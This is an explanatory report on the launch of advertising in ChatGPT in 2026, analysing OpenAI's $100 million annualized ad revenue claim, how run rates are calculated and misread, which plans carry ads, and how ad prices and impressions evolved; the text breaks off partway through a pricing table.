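# ChatGPT advertising reaches $100 million in annualized revenue (March 2026)

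## What OpenAI announced and what it was selling

On 26 March 2026, OpenAI told Reuters that its US test of ads in ChatGPT had passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of launch. Annualized revenue scales up revenue from a short recent period to a full year, so OpenAI had not yet earned that amount from ads. Before ChatGPT began showing ads on 9 February 2026, OpenAI's income came from subscriptions, contracts with companies, and usage fees from developers who build on its models.

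By early December 2026, annualized ad revenue was about thirty times the $100 million reached in March. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put it at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday shopping peak, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Nobody knows yet how much of that will last past the holidays.

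### The statement of 26 March

The spokesperson gave Reuters a good deal more than the headline figure. Babu (2026), in *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*, reported these points alongside it:

- OpenAI had more than 600 advertisers.
- About 85% of users were eligible to see ads.
- Fewer than 20% saw an ad on a given day.
- Nearly 80% of small and medium-sized businesses had signaled interest in ChatGPT ads.
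- Self-serve buying, in which a business buys ads through an online tool without a salesperson, would start in April.
- Tests in Canada, Australia and New Zealand would follow in the coming weeks.

OpenAI added that it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics," that few users dismissed the ads, and that the ads were getting more relevant.

All of this information comes from OpenAI, which sells the ads. On the same day, the company added a note to its launch post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that repeated the remarks about trust and listed the same three countries but omitted the revenue. The evidence for the $100 million is therefore what a spokesperson told reporters, without a monthly figure to support it.

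The other numbers vary in quality. The 600 figure is at least a count of advertisers, but the 80% figure for business interest is close to useless because Babu's report doesn't specify which businesses OpenAI asked or what counted as interest. The 85% and 20% figures are shares of people on the two ChatGPT plans that carry ads, not of all ChatGPT users, according to Campaign Asia's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Ads trial surpasses $100 million in six weeks*.

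OpenAI missed the April date and opened self-serve buying in early May. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "banked" over $100 million in the first six weeks, a common misreading of annualized revenue as money already received.

### Which plans carry ads

ChatGPT has ads only on its two cheapest plans, Free and Go. Go costs $8 a month in the United States and allows more messages, image creation, file uploads and memory than Free. It allows ten times more messages, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts displaying ads to some ChatGPT users in the US* (2026). OpenAI has kept ads out of the other five plans, which are Plus and Pro for individuals and Business, Enterprise and Education for organizations.

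Go was new to Americans. OpenAI had first sold it in India, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026), and had expanded it to 171 countries within about five months. It launched in the United States on 16 January 2026. OpenAI announced the launch that day in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the same post in which it announced that ads were coming to ChatGPT, including Go. At $8, Go cost less than half as much as the previous cheapest plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to start testing ChatGPT ads across free, Go tiers* (2026).

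Users can avoid ads by paying for Plus or Pro. Free users can also switch ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day and lose some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, can't switch ads off unless they move to a more expensive plan or drop back to Free, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

Advertisers could reach only the ChatGPT users who pay little or nothing, but people on Free alone make up the vast majority of weekly users, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026).

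### What the ad looks like and where it may appear

OpenAI was selling space for a labeled ad below ChatGPT's answers. In the sample it published at launch, a user asks for help with a potluck dinner and ChatGPT replies with tips. A separate card below the reply, marked as sponsored, shows an enchilada kit from a shop named Heirloom Groceries, with the price and cooking time. The user can click the card or dismiss it.

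OpenAI chose each ad by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation. Someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit or a grocery delivery service. In January OpenAI had mentioned only the current conversation as a basis for matching, but by launch day it also listed the user's past chats and past interactions with ads. If several advertisers matched, OpenAI showed the most relevant one first. Advertisers could not buy a place inside the answer, and OpenAI promised that ads would not affect the answer's content.

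In a second, more ambitious mock-up from January, a user asks about a trip to Santa Fe, sees a sponsored listing for desert cottages, and opens a chat to ask about them before booking. OpenAI said users might see this "soon," but the February test began with the plainer box.

In the January post OpenAI also set out five principles for the business:

1. Mission alignment: advertising exists to support OpenAI's mission and to make AI more accessible.
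2. Answer independence: ads do not influence the answers, and they stay separate and labeled.
3. Conversation privacy: advertisers do not get users' conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
4. Choice and control: users can turn off personalization, clear the data behind their ads, and always have some way to avoid ads altogether.
5. Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts user trust ahead of revenue.

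Anyone with a Free account can check whether OpenAI keeps its promises to label ads and place them below the answer. Its promises not to optimize for time spent or let money influence answers are harder to check, because outsiders cannot see the systems involved.

OpenAI's more concrete rules covered who could see ads and which topics the ads could appear near. The February test covered logged-in adults in the United States. OpenAI would not show ads to users who had given an age under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18. The prediction draws on signals such as how old the account is, what times of day the person uses it, and the general topics they discuss. OpenAI also would not show ads "near sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics."

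Because the last rule says "near," it governs where an ad appears and leaves open who may buy one. By October 2026 OpenAI accepted some health and financial services advertisers, provided they met its criteria and their ads stayed away from sensitive conversations. It accepted no political advertising. The rule's wording had also changed slightly. OpenAI had written "health" in January and February but now wrote "personal health," and it had dropped "or regulated" from its description of excluded topics. These changes could narrow the rule, since a question about how vaccines work is about health but perhaps not personal health, or they could be help-page edits that weren't meant to change it.

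By October, OpenAI was also showing ads to people who used ChatGPT without logging in. It has no account history from which to judge these users' ages, so it required the ads they saw to suit all audiences. Temporary Chats, which do not use or update ChatGPT's memory of a user, stayed free of ads.

### The vocabulary of the trade

Advertisers describe what they buy in a handful of terms, and most arguments about ChatGPT's ads turn on them.

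An impression is one showing of one ad to one user. CPM is the price an advertiser pays per thousand impressions (the M stands for *mille*, Latin for thousand), and CPC is the price per click. The click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click. A conversion is the action the advertiser ultimately wants from the user, such as buying something or signing up.

Suppose a company that sells meal kits buys 100,000 impressions at a CPM of $60, which is roughly what OpenAI charged at launch according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising. It pays 100 times $60, or $6,000. Say that 500 people click. The click-through rate is 0.5%, and each click has cost the company $12. If ten of those 500 people then order a kit, the company has ten conversions at $600 apiece, which is a terrible price for a customer who orders one dinner and a decent one for a customer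 who stays for three years. (The clicks and orders are made up. Only the $60 is real.)

If the same company buys by the click instead, at a CPC of $3, the same 500 clicks cost it $1,500, and OpenAI earns a quarter of what it earned before from the same 100,000 impressions. The advertiser bears the risk that nobody clicks under CPM, while the seller bears it under CPC. OpenAI launched with CPM, so its early revenue depended on how many ads it showed and at what price, and hardly at all on whether the ads worked.

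Advertisers had trouble finding out whether they did. OpenAI's early reports to them were weekly files of impressions and clicks, with nothing about conversions.

### From "last resort" to launch

Less than two years before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described advertising as "a last resort for us as a business model." The remark is sometimes wrongly dated to October 2024. Windows Central's *OpenAI is slapping ads into ChatGPT* places it at the Xfund Experiment Cup, which a venture capital firm held with Harvard. Josephy and Ravi's *‘That’s the Miracle’* covered the 1 May 2024 event for the student newspaper.

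Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling," and he liked that people who paid for ChatGPT could know that advertisers had not influenced the answers. OpenAI later tried to address the worry about advertiser influence with its principle of answer independence.

Altman came to accept advertising in stages, according to Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman's ChatGPT pivot*. In March 2025 he still preferred to take a commission of perhaps 2% on things people bought after researching them in ChatGPT, with no payment for placement. By the middle of that year he was "not totally against" ads. Later he told an interviewer that he loved Instagram's ads and that they had shown him things he would never have found otherwise.

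In September 2025 OpenAI advertised for an engineer to build advertising infrastructure. On 2 December Altman declared a "code red" and stopped the advertising work, because Google's Gemini models were gaining on ChatGPT and he wanted everyone on the core product. The pause lasted about six weeks, and OpenAI announced the advertising test on 16 January 2026. Olson (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, attributed the change of heart to money, which seems a better explanation than Instagram, and pointed out that OpenAI had burned through about $8 billion of cash in 2025.

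OpenAI began accepting advertisers on 6 February. Early advertisers included Target, Ford and Adobe. OpenAI asked each to commit at least $200,000, so the test was for large brands and the agencies that buy ads for them. Anthropic, a rival AI company, promised on 4 February to keep its chatbot Claude free of ads, and it ran commercials attacking OpenAI's plan during the Super Bowl on 8 February. OpenAI started showing ads on 9 February.

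Two days into the test, OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned and wrote in the *New York Times* that the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes. The first independent sightings of ads came from the search analytics firm Adthena around 20 February. On 2 March Criteo, a French company that places ads for about 17,000 advertisers, became the first advertising technology firm to join the test. On 11 March OpenAI began testing a dashboard called Ads Manager with a few partners.

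By late March, OpenAI had told advertisers that its ChatGPT ad test would run past April and had begun asking them for insertion orders, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain*. Insertion orders are contracts that fix a campaign's dates, terms and spending.

OpenAI also hired David Dugan to run its ad sales. He had spent 12 years at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, where he was vice president of global clients and agencies and looked after the biggest ad buyers. MediaPost's *Meta Ad Veteran David Dugan To Head OpenAI Ads Team* reported that he announced the move on LinkedIn on Monday, 23 March. This was six weeks after the launch and three days before the statement to Reuters. Dugan started work in early April, after OpenAI had reached the $100 million pace.

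## Annualized revenue and what it leaves out

The formula for annualized revenue depends on a window, the short stretch of time whose revenue the company scales up:

annualized revenue = revenue in the window × 365 ÷ number of days in the window

A bakery that takes in $7,000 in its first week has annualized revenue, also called a "run rate", of $365,000. But it has only $7,000 to pay the rent with.

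Annualizing revenue requires choosing a period to extrapolate from. OpenAI did not say which period it used, either in the statement that Babu reported on 26 March or in its later posts about ad revenue.

### How much OpenAI had earned by late March

A pace of $100 million a year is about $274,000 a day, or $8.3 million a month. OpenAI's ad sales started from zero on 9 February. If daily sales rose by the same amount every day and reached $274,000 on the forty-second day, the six-week total would be about $5.9 million, roughly half the $11.5 million that sales at the full pace from the first day would have brought in.

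With the same steady climb, OpenAI could have arrived at several different annualized figures:

| Window | Revenue in the window | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Last day | $0.27 million | $100 million |
| Last 7 days | $1.8 million | $93 million |
| Last 28 days | $5.2 million | $68 million |
| All 42 days | $5.9 million | $51 million |

The actual increase was probably steeper. In March, CNBC published estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT was serving about 600% more ads in the middle of the month than on 1 March, a sevenfold rise in two weeks, or a doubling roughly every five days. OpenAI was charging by the impression, so its revenue should have risen roughly in step. If sales had doubled every five days from the launch onward, OpenAI would have earned only $2 million to $3 million by the time it reached the $100 million pace, most of it in the final week. This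 is a low-end guess, because Sensor Tower was estimating from outside the company and no business grows that smoothly.

The upper limit is more certain. OpenAI had earned at most about $11.5 million from ads when it passed $100 million in annualized ad revenue, unless daily sales had peaked early and then fallen, which nobody has suggested.

Companies often calculate annualized revenue by multiplying one month's revenue by 12, a measure analysts consider "sometimes misleading," according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story published by KSL. OpenAI can't have used a full calendar month for its March figure, because ads ran for only 20 days of February and March wasn't over. It could have used the latest 30 days, but that period would have included some of the slowest weeks of the test. A window of a week or two seems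 more likely, which would put the revenue earned so far in the low or middle single-digit millions.

On 31 March OpenAI (2026) repeated the $100 million figure in a post about its latest funding round, in which investors had committed $122 billion. There it gave annualized revenue for ads but monthly revenue for the whole company, which was $2 billion. Ads were bringing in a little over $8 million a month, or about 0.4% of that total.

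### Earned revenue, recurring revenue and commitments

Three other quantities are easy to confuse with annualized revenue, and the March figure has passed for at least one of them.

Recognized revenue is what a company has earned in a given period under accounting rules. When OpenAI sells an ad by the impression, it earns the money by showing the ad. A careful company bases its annualized figure on recognized revenue.

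Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of subscriptions that customers have already signed up for. If 10,000 people pay $8 a month for Go, OpenAI has $960,000 in ARR, and the money keeps coming until they cancel. People in the technology business also use ARR to mean an annualized run rate, and OpenAI used the abbreviation for its ads on 31 March without defining it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to sell more ads in ChatGPT* then reported $100 million in "annual recurring revenue." Ad sales don't recur the way subscriptions do, because an advertiser decides whether to buy another campaign when one ends. An annualized run rate is the meaning that fits, and the spokesperson had told Reuters "annualized."

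Commitments are harder to rule out. The $200,000 or more that each early advertiser had promised would become revenue only as OpenAI showed the ads, and CNBC reported that OpenAI would return any unspent money. According to The Decoder, OpenAI extended the test past the end of March because it wasn't showing ads often enough to spend the budgets. In Digiday's *As OpenAI’s ChatGPT ad delivery improves*, one advertising executive reported spending $2,500 of a $250,000 commitment in four weeks.

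These accounts are hard to reconcile with the $100 million figure. OpenAI had a little over 600 advertisers, so $274,000 a day works out to about $3,200 per advertiser per week. A senior executive at a major agency told Digiday that, until mid-April, OpenAI could spend only about $100 of each client's budget per week. At that rate, 600 advertisers would spend about $3 million a year. Commitments of $200,000 from each would total $120 million, so OpenAI may have been counting commitments rather than actual spending.

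The $100 million figure probably reflects ads that OpenAI had shown, not spending that advertisers had promised. OpenAI was moving to a monthly minimum of $30,000 to $50,000 around this time, so many of the 600 advertisers may never have promised $200,000. Campaign Asia reported that the spokesperson attributed the revenue to the fewer than 20% of eligible users who saw ads on a given day, which implies that the ads had already run. OpenAI also put the figure in a funding announcement, where presenting promises as revenue would be a serious matter. The executives who talked to Digiday were anonymous and frustrated with the test, and a few big advertisers with better luck could have accounted for much of the spending.

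The $100 million figure is therefore most likely based on revenue from ads shown over a short period in March. Still, chance in which advertisers were sampled seems unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the ad revenue it recognized in the first quarter.

### A pace mistaken for income

Axios wrote in May that OpenAI had "banked" over $100 million, citing Reuters, but Reuters had reported an annualized pace. OpenAI had earned at most $11.5 million, so Axios overstated OpenAI's income about ninefold, and by more than that because sales must have climbed from zero.

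Later figures show that the Axios version can't be right. Revenue of $100 million in 42 days is $2.4 million a day, or about $870 million a year. OpenAI announced a $1 billion annualized rate on 31 August in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). If Axios were right, the business would have grown by only 15% in the five months when OpenAI went from 600 advertisers to tens of thousands and from one country to more than 40.

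Campaign Asia used the word "annualised" in its report but not in the headline, so anyone who read only the headline would have got the same mistaken idea as Axios.

A milder version of the mistake is to measure an annualized pace against a target for a year's total. eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* treated the August figure as progress toward OpenAI's goal of $2.5 billion in ad revenue by the end of 2026. It is progress, but a pace of $1 billion a year would bring in only about $334 million over the last four months of 2026. If the $2.5 billion is what OpenAI expects to earn over the year, as Axios reported in April, reaching a $2.5 billion pace in December wouldn't meet the goal.

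### Extrapolating from Cyber Monday

The $3 billion rate that Sarah Friar gave in early December is less reliable than the $1 billion figure from August, although nobody seems to have misread it. EconoTimes reported it on 4 December, four days after Cyber Monday, without saying what period it was based on. If that period began on Cyber Monday, it was at most a few days long.

If Friar extrapolated from Cyber Monday alone, an extra $2.7 million of ad sales that day would have added $1 billion to the annualized figure. The pre-holiday pace of $2 billion a year is about $5.5 million a day, and a pace of $3 billion is about $8.2 million.

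If Friar used a one-day window, spending about 50% above normal that day would explain the jump without any lasting growth. If Friar used a full week, spending would have had to average about 50% above normal across the week, which is also believable because the week up to Cyber Monday includes Black Friday. Either window would fall in the busiest shopping days of the year, when brands raise their budgets and bid against each other for ad space.

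The formula overstates annual sales when applied to such days. *Cyber Monday online shopping hits record $15.6B* (Revell, 2026) cites Adobe data showing that online shoppers spent $15.6 billion on Cyber Monday 2026, the most ever in one day. Multiplying that by 365 gives $5.7 trillion a year, several times what Americans actually spend online. No retail analyst would publish that figure, but annualizing an ad business's revenue from the same Monday to get $3 billion uses the same arithmetic.

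Retailers and media companies usually adjust for the holidays by comparing revenue with the same weeks a year earlier. OpenAI can't, because it had no ads in December 2025. The first useful evidence will come in January and February 2027, when advertisers generally cut spending. If annualized revenue is still near $3 billion then, Friar's figure will have been fair, and possibly low.

### The $50 billion and $70 billion figures

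Even with a sensible time window, revenue figures can differ if people disagree about what counts as revenue. Two figures for OpenAI's whole business in September 2026 differed by $20 billion.

On 29 September, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October, the *Financial Times* put it at almost $50 billion. The same day, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios, attributed the gap to sales through partners, chiefly the cloud companies that resell AI models to their own customers. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. American accounting rules allow both methods, and the choice depends on factors such as which company controls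 the relationship with the customer. Investors wanted to compare the two companies, so someone recalculated OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method and got $70 billion.

Who that someone was remains unclear. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, collected the accounts, and they conflict:

- Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the higher figure to investors at a separate event.
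- The *Financial Times* attributed it to OpenAI's investors.
- A source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI.
- The Information, a technology news site, traced it to one investor's estimate, which followed a statement by Friar that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

The Information's account suggests a simpler explanation than partner sales, which is that the investor may have applied the 70% growth to the wrong starting figure. Reporters had put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion in mid-August, and 70% growth from $40 billion gives $68 billion. But Friar was measuring growth from the end of June, when the rate must have been lower. If it reached $50 billion in September, it was about $29 billion at the end of June. The August figure was also too high because it included money that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April from Microsoft's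 sales of its models. Nobody has confirmed that the investor made this mistake, but the numbers fit it closely.

Quarterly revenue is a good check on these annualized figures. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to KSL, and $10 billion in the third, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in the newsletter *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. A $50 billion annualized pace in September means about $4.2 billion for the month. That leaves $5.8 billion for July and August, or $2.9 billion a month, a reasonable increase from the second quarter's average of $2.2 billion. A $70 billion pace would mean $5.8 billion in September and only $2.1 billion a month in July and August, so revenue would have had to fall slightly over the summer and then nearly triple. The $70 billion figure was therefore implausible by OpenAI's own way of counting, though the third-quarter total was not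 yet public in early October, when the two figures were in the news.

OpenAI's ad figures have a similar gap. OpenAI sells many of its ads through agencies and technology firms such as Criteo. When an advertiser pays $100 through one of these partners and the partner keeps some of it, OpenAI could count the whole $100 or only what it receives. Neither the March statement nor the August post includes that detail. The amounts involved are surely smaller than $20 billion, but they could matter as a share of the total.

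### When a run rate is useful

A run rate is a good guide when the coming months resemble the period it is based on. OpenAI's company-wide figure for September was accurate for the next two months. Annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Forecasts of further growth were less accurate. OpenAI had told investors in the autumn to expect $70 billion or more by the end of the year, as Dina reported, and its results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below its internal projections. A run rate assumes no growth, which makes it more cautious than most of what startups tell investors.

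A long window evens out weekends, holidays and unusually large orders, but in a fast-growing business it also includes older, lower sales. For the steady climb in the table, the 28-day figure was a third below the latest day's. A short window reflects current growth but exaggerates peaks. One or two weeks is a defensible choice for a business growing as fast as OpenAI's ads were in March, but not for the same business at the end of November, when holiday advertising would inflate the figure.

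Annualizing the first weeks of spending also assumes that the advertisers who were trying out ChatGPT would keep buying, or that others would replace them. Much of the early money in ChatGPT ads came from budgets that companies set aside for experiments, which run out unless they are renewed.

Run rates can also mislead when they are compared with full-year revenue. EconoTimes set Friar's $3 billion beside the roughly $35 billion that OpenAI projected for all of 2026, and warned that the two aren't equivalent. Dividing the first by the second would put ads at nearly 9% of OpenAI's revenue. If both figures are run rates from before the holiday peak, $2 billion for ads and $50 billion for the company, the share is 4%.

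Still, a new business needs some measure, and the alternatives in March were poor. OpenAI had not sold ads for a full quarter, let alone a year. It had earned a few million dollars from them, most of it probably in the last week or two, so an investor could have learned very little from the total about how big the business had become. Mills considers annualized revenue far more suitable for early-stage startups than for public companies, whose investors prefer actual revenue. OpenAI as a whole was preparing to go public in 2026 and should meet the stricter standard, but its ad business was only six weeks old.

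The March figure of $100 million turned out to be much too low as a forecast of OpenAI's ad revenue over the following year. By late August the annualized pace was $1 billion, and at that pace, September to November alone would have brought in about $250 million.

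## How many people saw ads and what advertisers paid

OpenAI's daily ad revenue is the product of four numbers:

daily revenue = eligible users × share shown an ad that day × ads per person shown × price per ad

The price per ad is the CPM divided by 1,000. If OpenAI has 1,000 eligible users, shows 10% of them two ads each in one day, and charges a CPM of $60, or six cents an ad, it earns $12 that day. Doubling the number of eligible users, the share who see ads, the number of ads each person sees, or the CPM would double that revenue if the other three stayed the same. But a company that shows twice as many ads usually has to charge less for each one.

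In March OpenAI gave percentages for the first two factors but no figure for the third. Most of the information about price came from advertisers and their agencies. Annualized revenue of $100 million works out to about $274,000 a day, which is enough, together with these figures, to narrow down what remains unknown.

### What the 85% and the 20% are shares of

The spokesperson said 85% of users were eligible for ads and fewer than 20% saw one on a given day, but news outlets disagreed about which users these percentages referred to.

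Babu wrote only "users," which can't mean everyone who uses ChatGPT, because the test covered only the United States and most users live elsewhere. Campaign Asia and The Keyword, a marketing news site, applied the 85% to US users on Free and Go. EMARKETER applied it to all of ChatGPT's estimated 94.7 million US users, which gives about 80 million eligible people.

The Free and Go version is more likely. On EMARKETER's version, the ineligible 15% would have to include every subscriber on the ad-free plans, minors, and people who had switched ads off. It would also have to include some adults on Free and Go whom OpenAI hadn't reached yet, since EMARKETER reported that the company was still planning to bring ads to all US users of those plans. That is a lot of people to fit into 15%. Nobody has published the number of US Free and Go users, so this report uses 80 million as a stand-in, which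 is probably a little high.

The word "daily" is a bigger problem, because the 20% could be a share of all eligible users, including people who open ChatGPT twice a month, or only of those who used it that day.

Audience figures from the measurement firm Comscore, which EMARKETER published in the same article, help to choose between them. Comscore counted 72.9 million US visitors to ChatGPT in January 2026. They averaged 7.9 minutes per visit and 79.4 minutes over the month, or about ten visits each. That makes roughly 24 million visits a day, from at most that many people, since some visited more than once a day.

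If OpenAI had shown ads to nearly 20% of all 80 million eligible people each day, it would have reached about 16 million, or two-thirds of everyone who used ChatGPT that day. Advertisers who complained that OpenAI hardly showed their ads would have been badly mistaken. If the 20% is a share of the eligible people who used ChatGPT that day, the number who saw an ad was at most about 4 million, which fits the complaints much better. (Comscore may have missed some use of the mobile app, in which case both the 24 million and the 4 million are too low.)

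### Working back from $274,000 a day

Dividing daily revenue by the price per impression gives the number of impressions per day. The table does this for four CPMs (prices per thousand impressions) that advertisers or reporters mentioned between February and April. The last column shows the largest share of the 80 million eligible people who could have seen an ad, which assumes each viewer saw only one.

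| CPM | Impressions a day | Largest possible share of eligible people |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 4.6 million | 6% |
| $45 | 6.1 million | 8% |
| $25 | 11 million | 14% |
| $15 | 18.3 million | 23% |

To reach 20% of 80 million people every day on $274,000 a day, OpenAI would have had to sell ads at a CPM of $17 or less. Nobody reported prices that low in March. If the true figure were 6%, a spokesperson would also be unlikely to say "fewer than 20%," especially when trying to impress investors with how small a share of the audience had produced the revenue, though a cautious one might. So the price data also favor the smaller base of people who used ChatGPT that day.

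If 4 million people saw ads each day, they saw an average of just over one each at a $60 CPM, or nearly three at $25. Averaged over all of Comscore's monthly visitors, the 4.6 million daily impressions at $60 come to about two ads per person per month, and the 11 million at $25 come to about five. Many Americans could have used ChatGPT throughout March without noticing that it had ads.

### How the outside estimates compare

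No outside firm published a daily impression count for March that could confirm either the 4.6 million or the 11 million figure. Sensor Tower estimated only the sevenfold growth in the first half of the month. If OpenAI was showing 4.6 million ads a day by mid-March, it was showing about 650,000 a day at the start of the month. At the launch price, those ads would have brought in $39,000 a day, or $14 million in annualized revenue.

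Sensor Tower bases its estimates on a panel of adults who let it track the ads they receive, according to *More than 1,400 Brands Have Tested ChatGPT Ads Since Launch*, an issue of analyst Debra Aho Williamson's newsletter, The AI Ad Economy. Its data up to late May covered only US panel members using ChatGPT's Android app, so it missed ads on iPhones and desktop computers. When ads were rare, a few hundred extra ads among panel members could have changed the estimate considerably. Such a panel is better at showing whether advertising is rising or falling than at measuring how much there is.

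Other evidence also suggests that ads were very rare at first. According to PPC Land, Adthena ran more than 500 prompts around 20 February and found ads in about 0.8% of the responses, or roughly four. Insider Intelligence's *As Ads Come to ChatGPT, AI’s Promise as a Purchase Driver Grows* (2026), which Sensor Tower sponsored, reports that the share of users seeing ads grew more than fiftyfold. If that share ended up just under 20%, it had started below 0.4%, so the growth looks large partly because the starting share was so small.

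Sensor Tower's count of advertisers is a better check on OpenAI because both companies gave a number. Sensor Tower tracked 30 advertisers in the first week, 117 by 1 March and more than 600 by early April, The AI Ad Economy reported. OpenAI had claimed more than 600 on 26 March. The two totals are close, although Sensor Tower's included everyone who had ever advertised. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s ad inventory expands, attracts big brands despite basic ad tools* gives a separate Sensor Tower count of only about 300 in April. The lower number probably counts advertisers active in that month. If so, perhaps half of the brands that had tried ChatGPT by early April were buying enough ads to show up in Sensor Tower's panel.

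Ad impressions were unevenly spread among advertisers in the first weeks. The electronics retailer Best Buy accounted for 28.3% of the impressions Sensor Tower tracked in the week ending 15 February, under 2% by early April, and none by mid-May.

### The opening price and the price of entry

PPC Land compared the launch CPM of about $60 with the price of ads during NFL games and on premium streaming services. The Keyword put it at roughly three times Meta's average. Other averages make the gap much wider. Digiday's *‘Everything is coming down’* listed these from the advertising agency Gupta Media:

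| Where the ad appears | Average CPM |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | $39.19 |
| Google Display (ads on other websites) | $10.33 |
| Instagram | $7.63 |
| Facebook | $4.82 |
| TikTok | $3.02 |

By these figures, ChatGPT's launch price was eight times Instagram's and twelve times Facebook's. Averages depend heavily on which campaigns an agency runs, so the multiple for a given advertiser could be anywhere in that range. LinkedIn is the useful comparison, because advertisers have paid its high prices for years to reach people in a professional setting. OpenAI was similarly arguing that reaching people in the middle of a decision was worth a high price.

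New sellers of ads often start near $60 per thousand impressions. AdExchanger's *How ChatGPT Justifies Its CPMs; Is “Chatbot Ads” Its Own Specialty?* (2026) pointed out that Netflix and the AI search engine Perplexity both did, and that early buyers are partly paying for some press coverage and some credit with clients and colleagues. Those benefits wear off. Netflix opened at $55 to $65 in 2022 and fell to $20 to $30 within a year, Digiday reported.

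OpenAI confirmed to the trade magazine Adweek that the minimum commitment was $200,000, but PPC Land reported that some agencies had heard $250,000. PPC Land described the minimum as a deliberate filter. OpenAI had few ads to sell and no way to track purchases, so it wanted buyers who could treat the money as the cost of an experiment.

By mid-April the minimum had fallen to $50,000. Criteo was asking its clients for $50,000 to $100,000, and OpenAI said it did not manage those commitments, according to Marketing Brew's *OpenAI’s ads pilot is getting more accessible to some advertisers* (2026). The self-serve tool removed the six-figure barrier on 5 May, according to Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search*.

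### From $60 to $25

The price fell along with the minimum. Nine weeks after launch, one agency told Digiday that its average CPM was about $45, and an executive who bought through Criteo had recently paid between $25 and $35. Digiday also reported that the magazine Ad Age had found prices as low as $15. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reported in late June that the price had dropped from $60 to $25 in ten weeks, but those weeks also ended in April, so the two articles describe the same fall.

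OpenAI hadn't cut its official price. Asad Awan, its head of monetization, told Marketing Brew in late April that advertisers could still enter only $60, which the system treated as their maximum bid in an auction, so they could pay less. About two weeks earlier, Digiday had reported that ChatGPT had no live auction. Either OpenAI had introduced one since then or the buyers hadn't been told how the system worked. Either would explain why agencies paid such different amounts for what looked like the same product.

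In late August, AdExchanger still put ChatGPT's CPMs at around $60, which is harder to explain. Some large brands may have been paying that much. But most campaigns were no longer using CPM in its original form by then, so it is more likely that people still had the launch price in mind.

The reports of prices below $60 all date from April, after OpenAI had passed $100 million in annualized revenue, so impressions in late March were probably closer to 4.6 million a day than to 11 million.

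### Paying for clicks and outcomes

On 5 May OpenAI gave advertisers the option to pay per click. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) described CPM as a preliminary way to gauge demand and argued that a click from someone comparing products is a meaningful sign that the ad was relevant.

To compare the two ways of paying, convert the price per click into an effective CPM:

effective CPM = CPC × click-through rate × 1,000

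Early advertisers reported click-through rates as low as 0.91%. At that rate, $3 clicks would earn OpenAI about $27 per thousand impressions, close to the $25 that some advertisers paying by impression were charged in April. OpenAI would have needed about $6.60 a click to match its launch price.

Actual prices per click ranged from $3 to $22 in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), which noted that OpenAI had published no benchmarks to explain the range. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) cited an account that paid only $1.72. *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S* (Southern, 2026) reported in September that the US click-through rate had still not passed 1%. Even at 1%, prices of $1.72, $3 and $22 per click give effective CPMs of $17, $30 and $220.

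The $220 can't be typical of the whole business. It might come from an industry where one customer is worth hundreds of dollars, or from an advertiser who hadn't yet learned to bid. Finance is a likely example of such an industry, since a bank can pay far more for a new credit card customer than a shop can to sell a pair of socks. Financial companies' share of US spending on ChatGPT ads rose from 2% in April to 13% in August, according to Sensor Tower data in PPC Land.

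By the end of August, most campaigns used either CPC or "outcome-optimized" bidding, according to OpenAI. In outcome-optimized bidding, the advertiser chooses a result, such as purchases, and software adjusts the bids to get more of it. The advertiser may still pay for ads that don't lead to a purchase.

A majority of campaigns may account for a much smaller share of spending. Tens of thousands of advertisers were using ChatGPT by then, many of them small, and a florist's $200 campaign counts the same as an airline's $2 million one. In August OpenAI introduced an automated bidding option named "Maximize results" and preselected it for eligible new ad groups. This probably increased the use of automated bidding, since some advertisers will have left the default in place.

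### Why a lower price can bring in more money

In a hypothetical example, four advertisers each want a million impressions a day, and OpenAI charges them all the same price. A bank will pay up to $60 per thousand impressions (CPM), a retailer up to $40, a language school up to $25 and a survey company up to $15.

| Impressions sold a day | Highest price that sells them all | Daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
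| 1 million | $60 | $60,000 |
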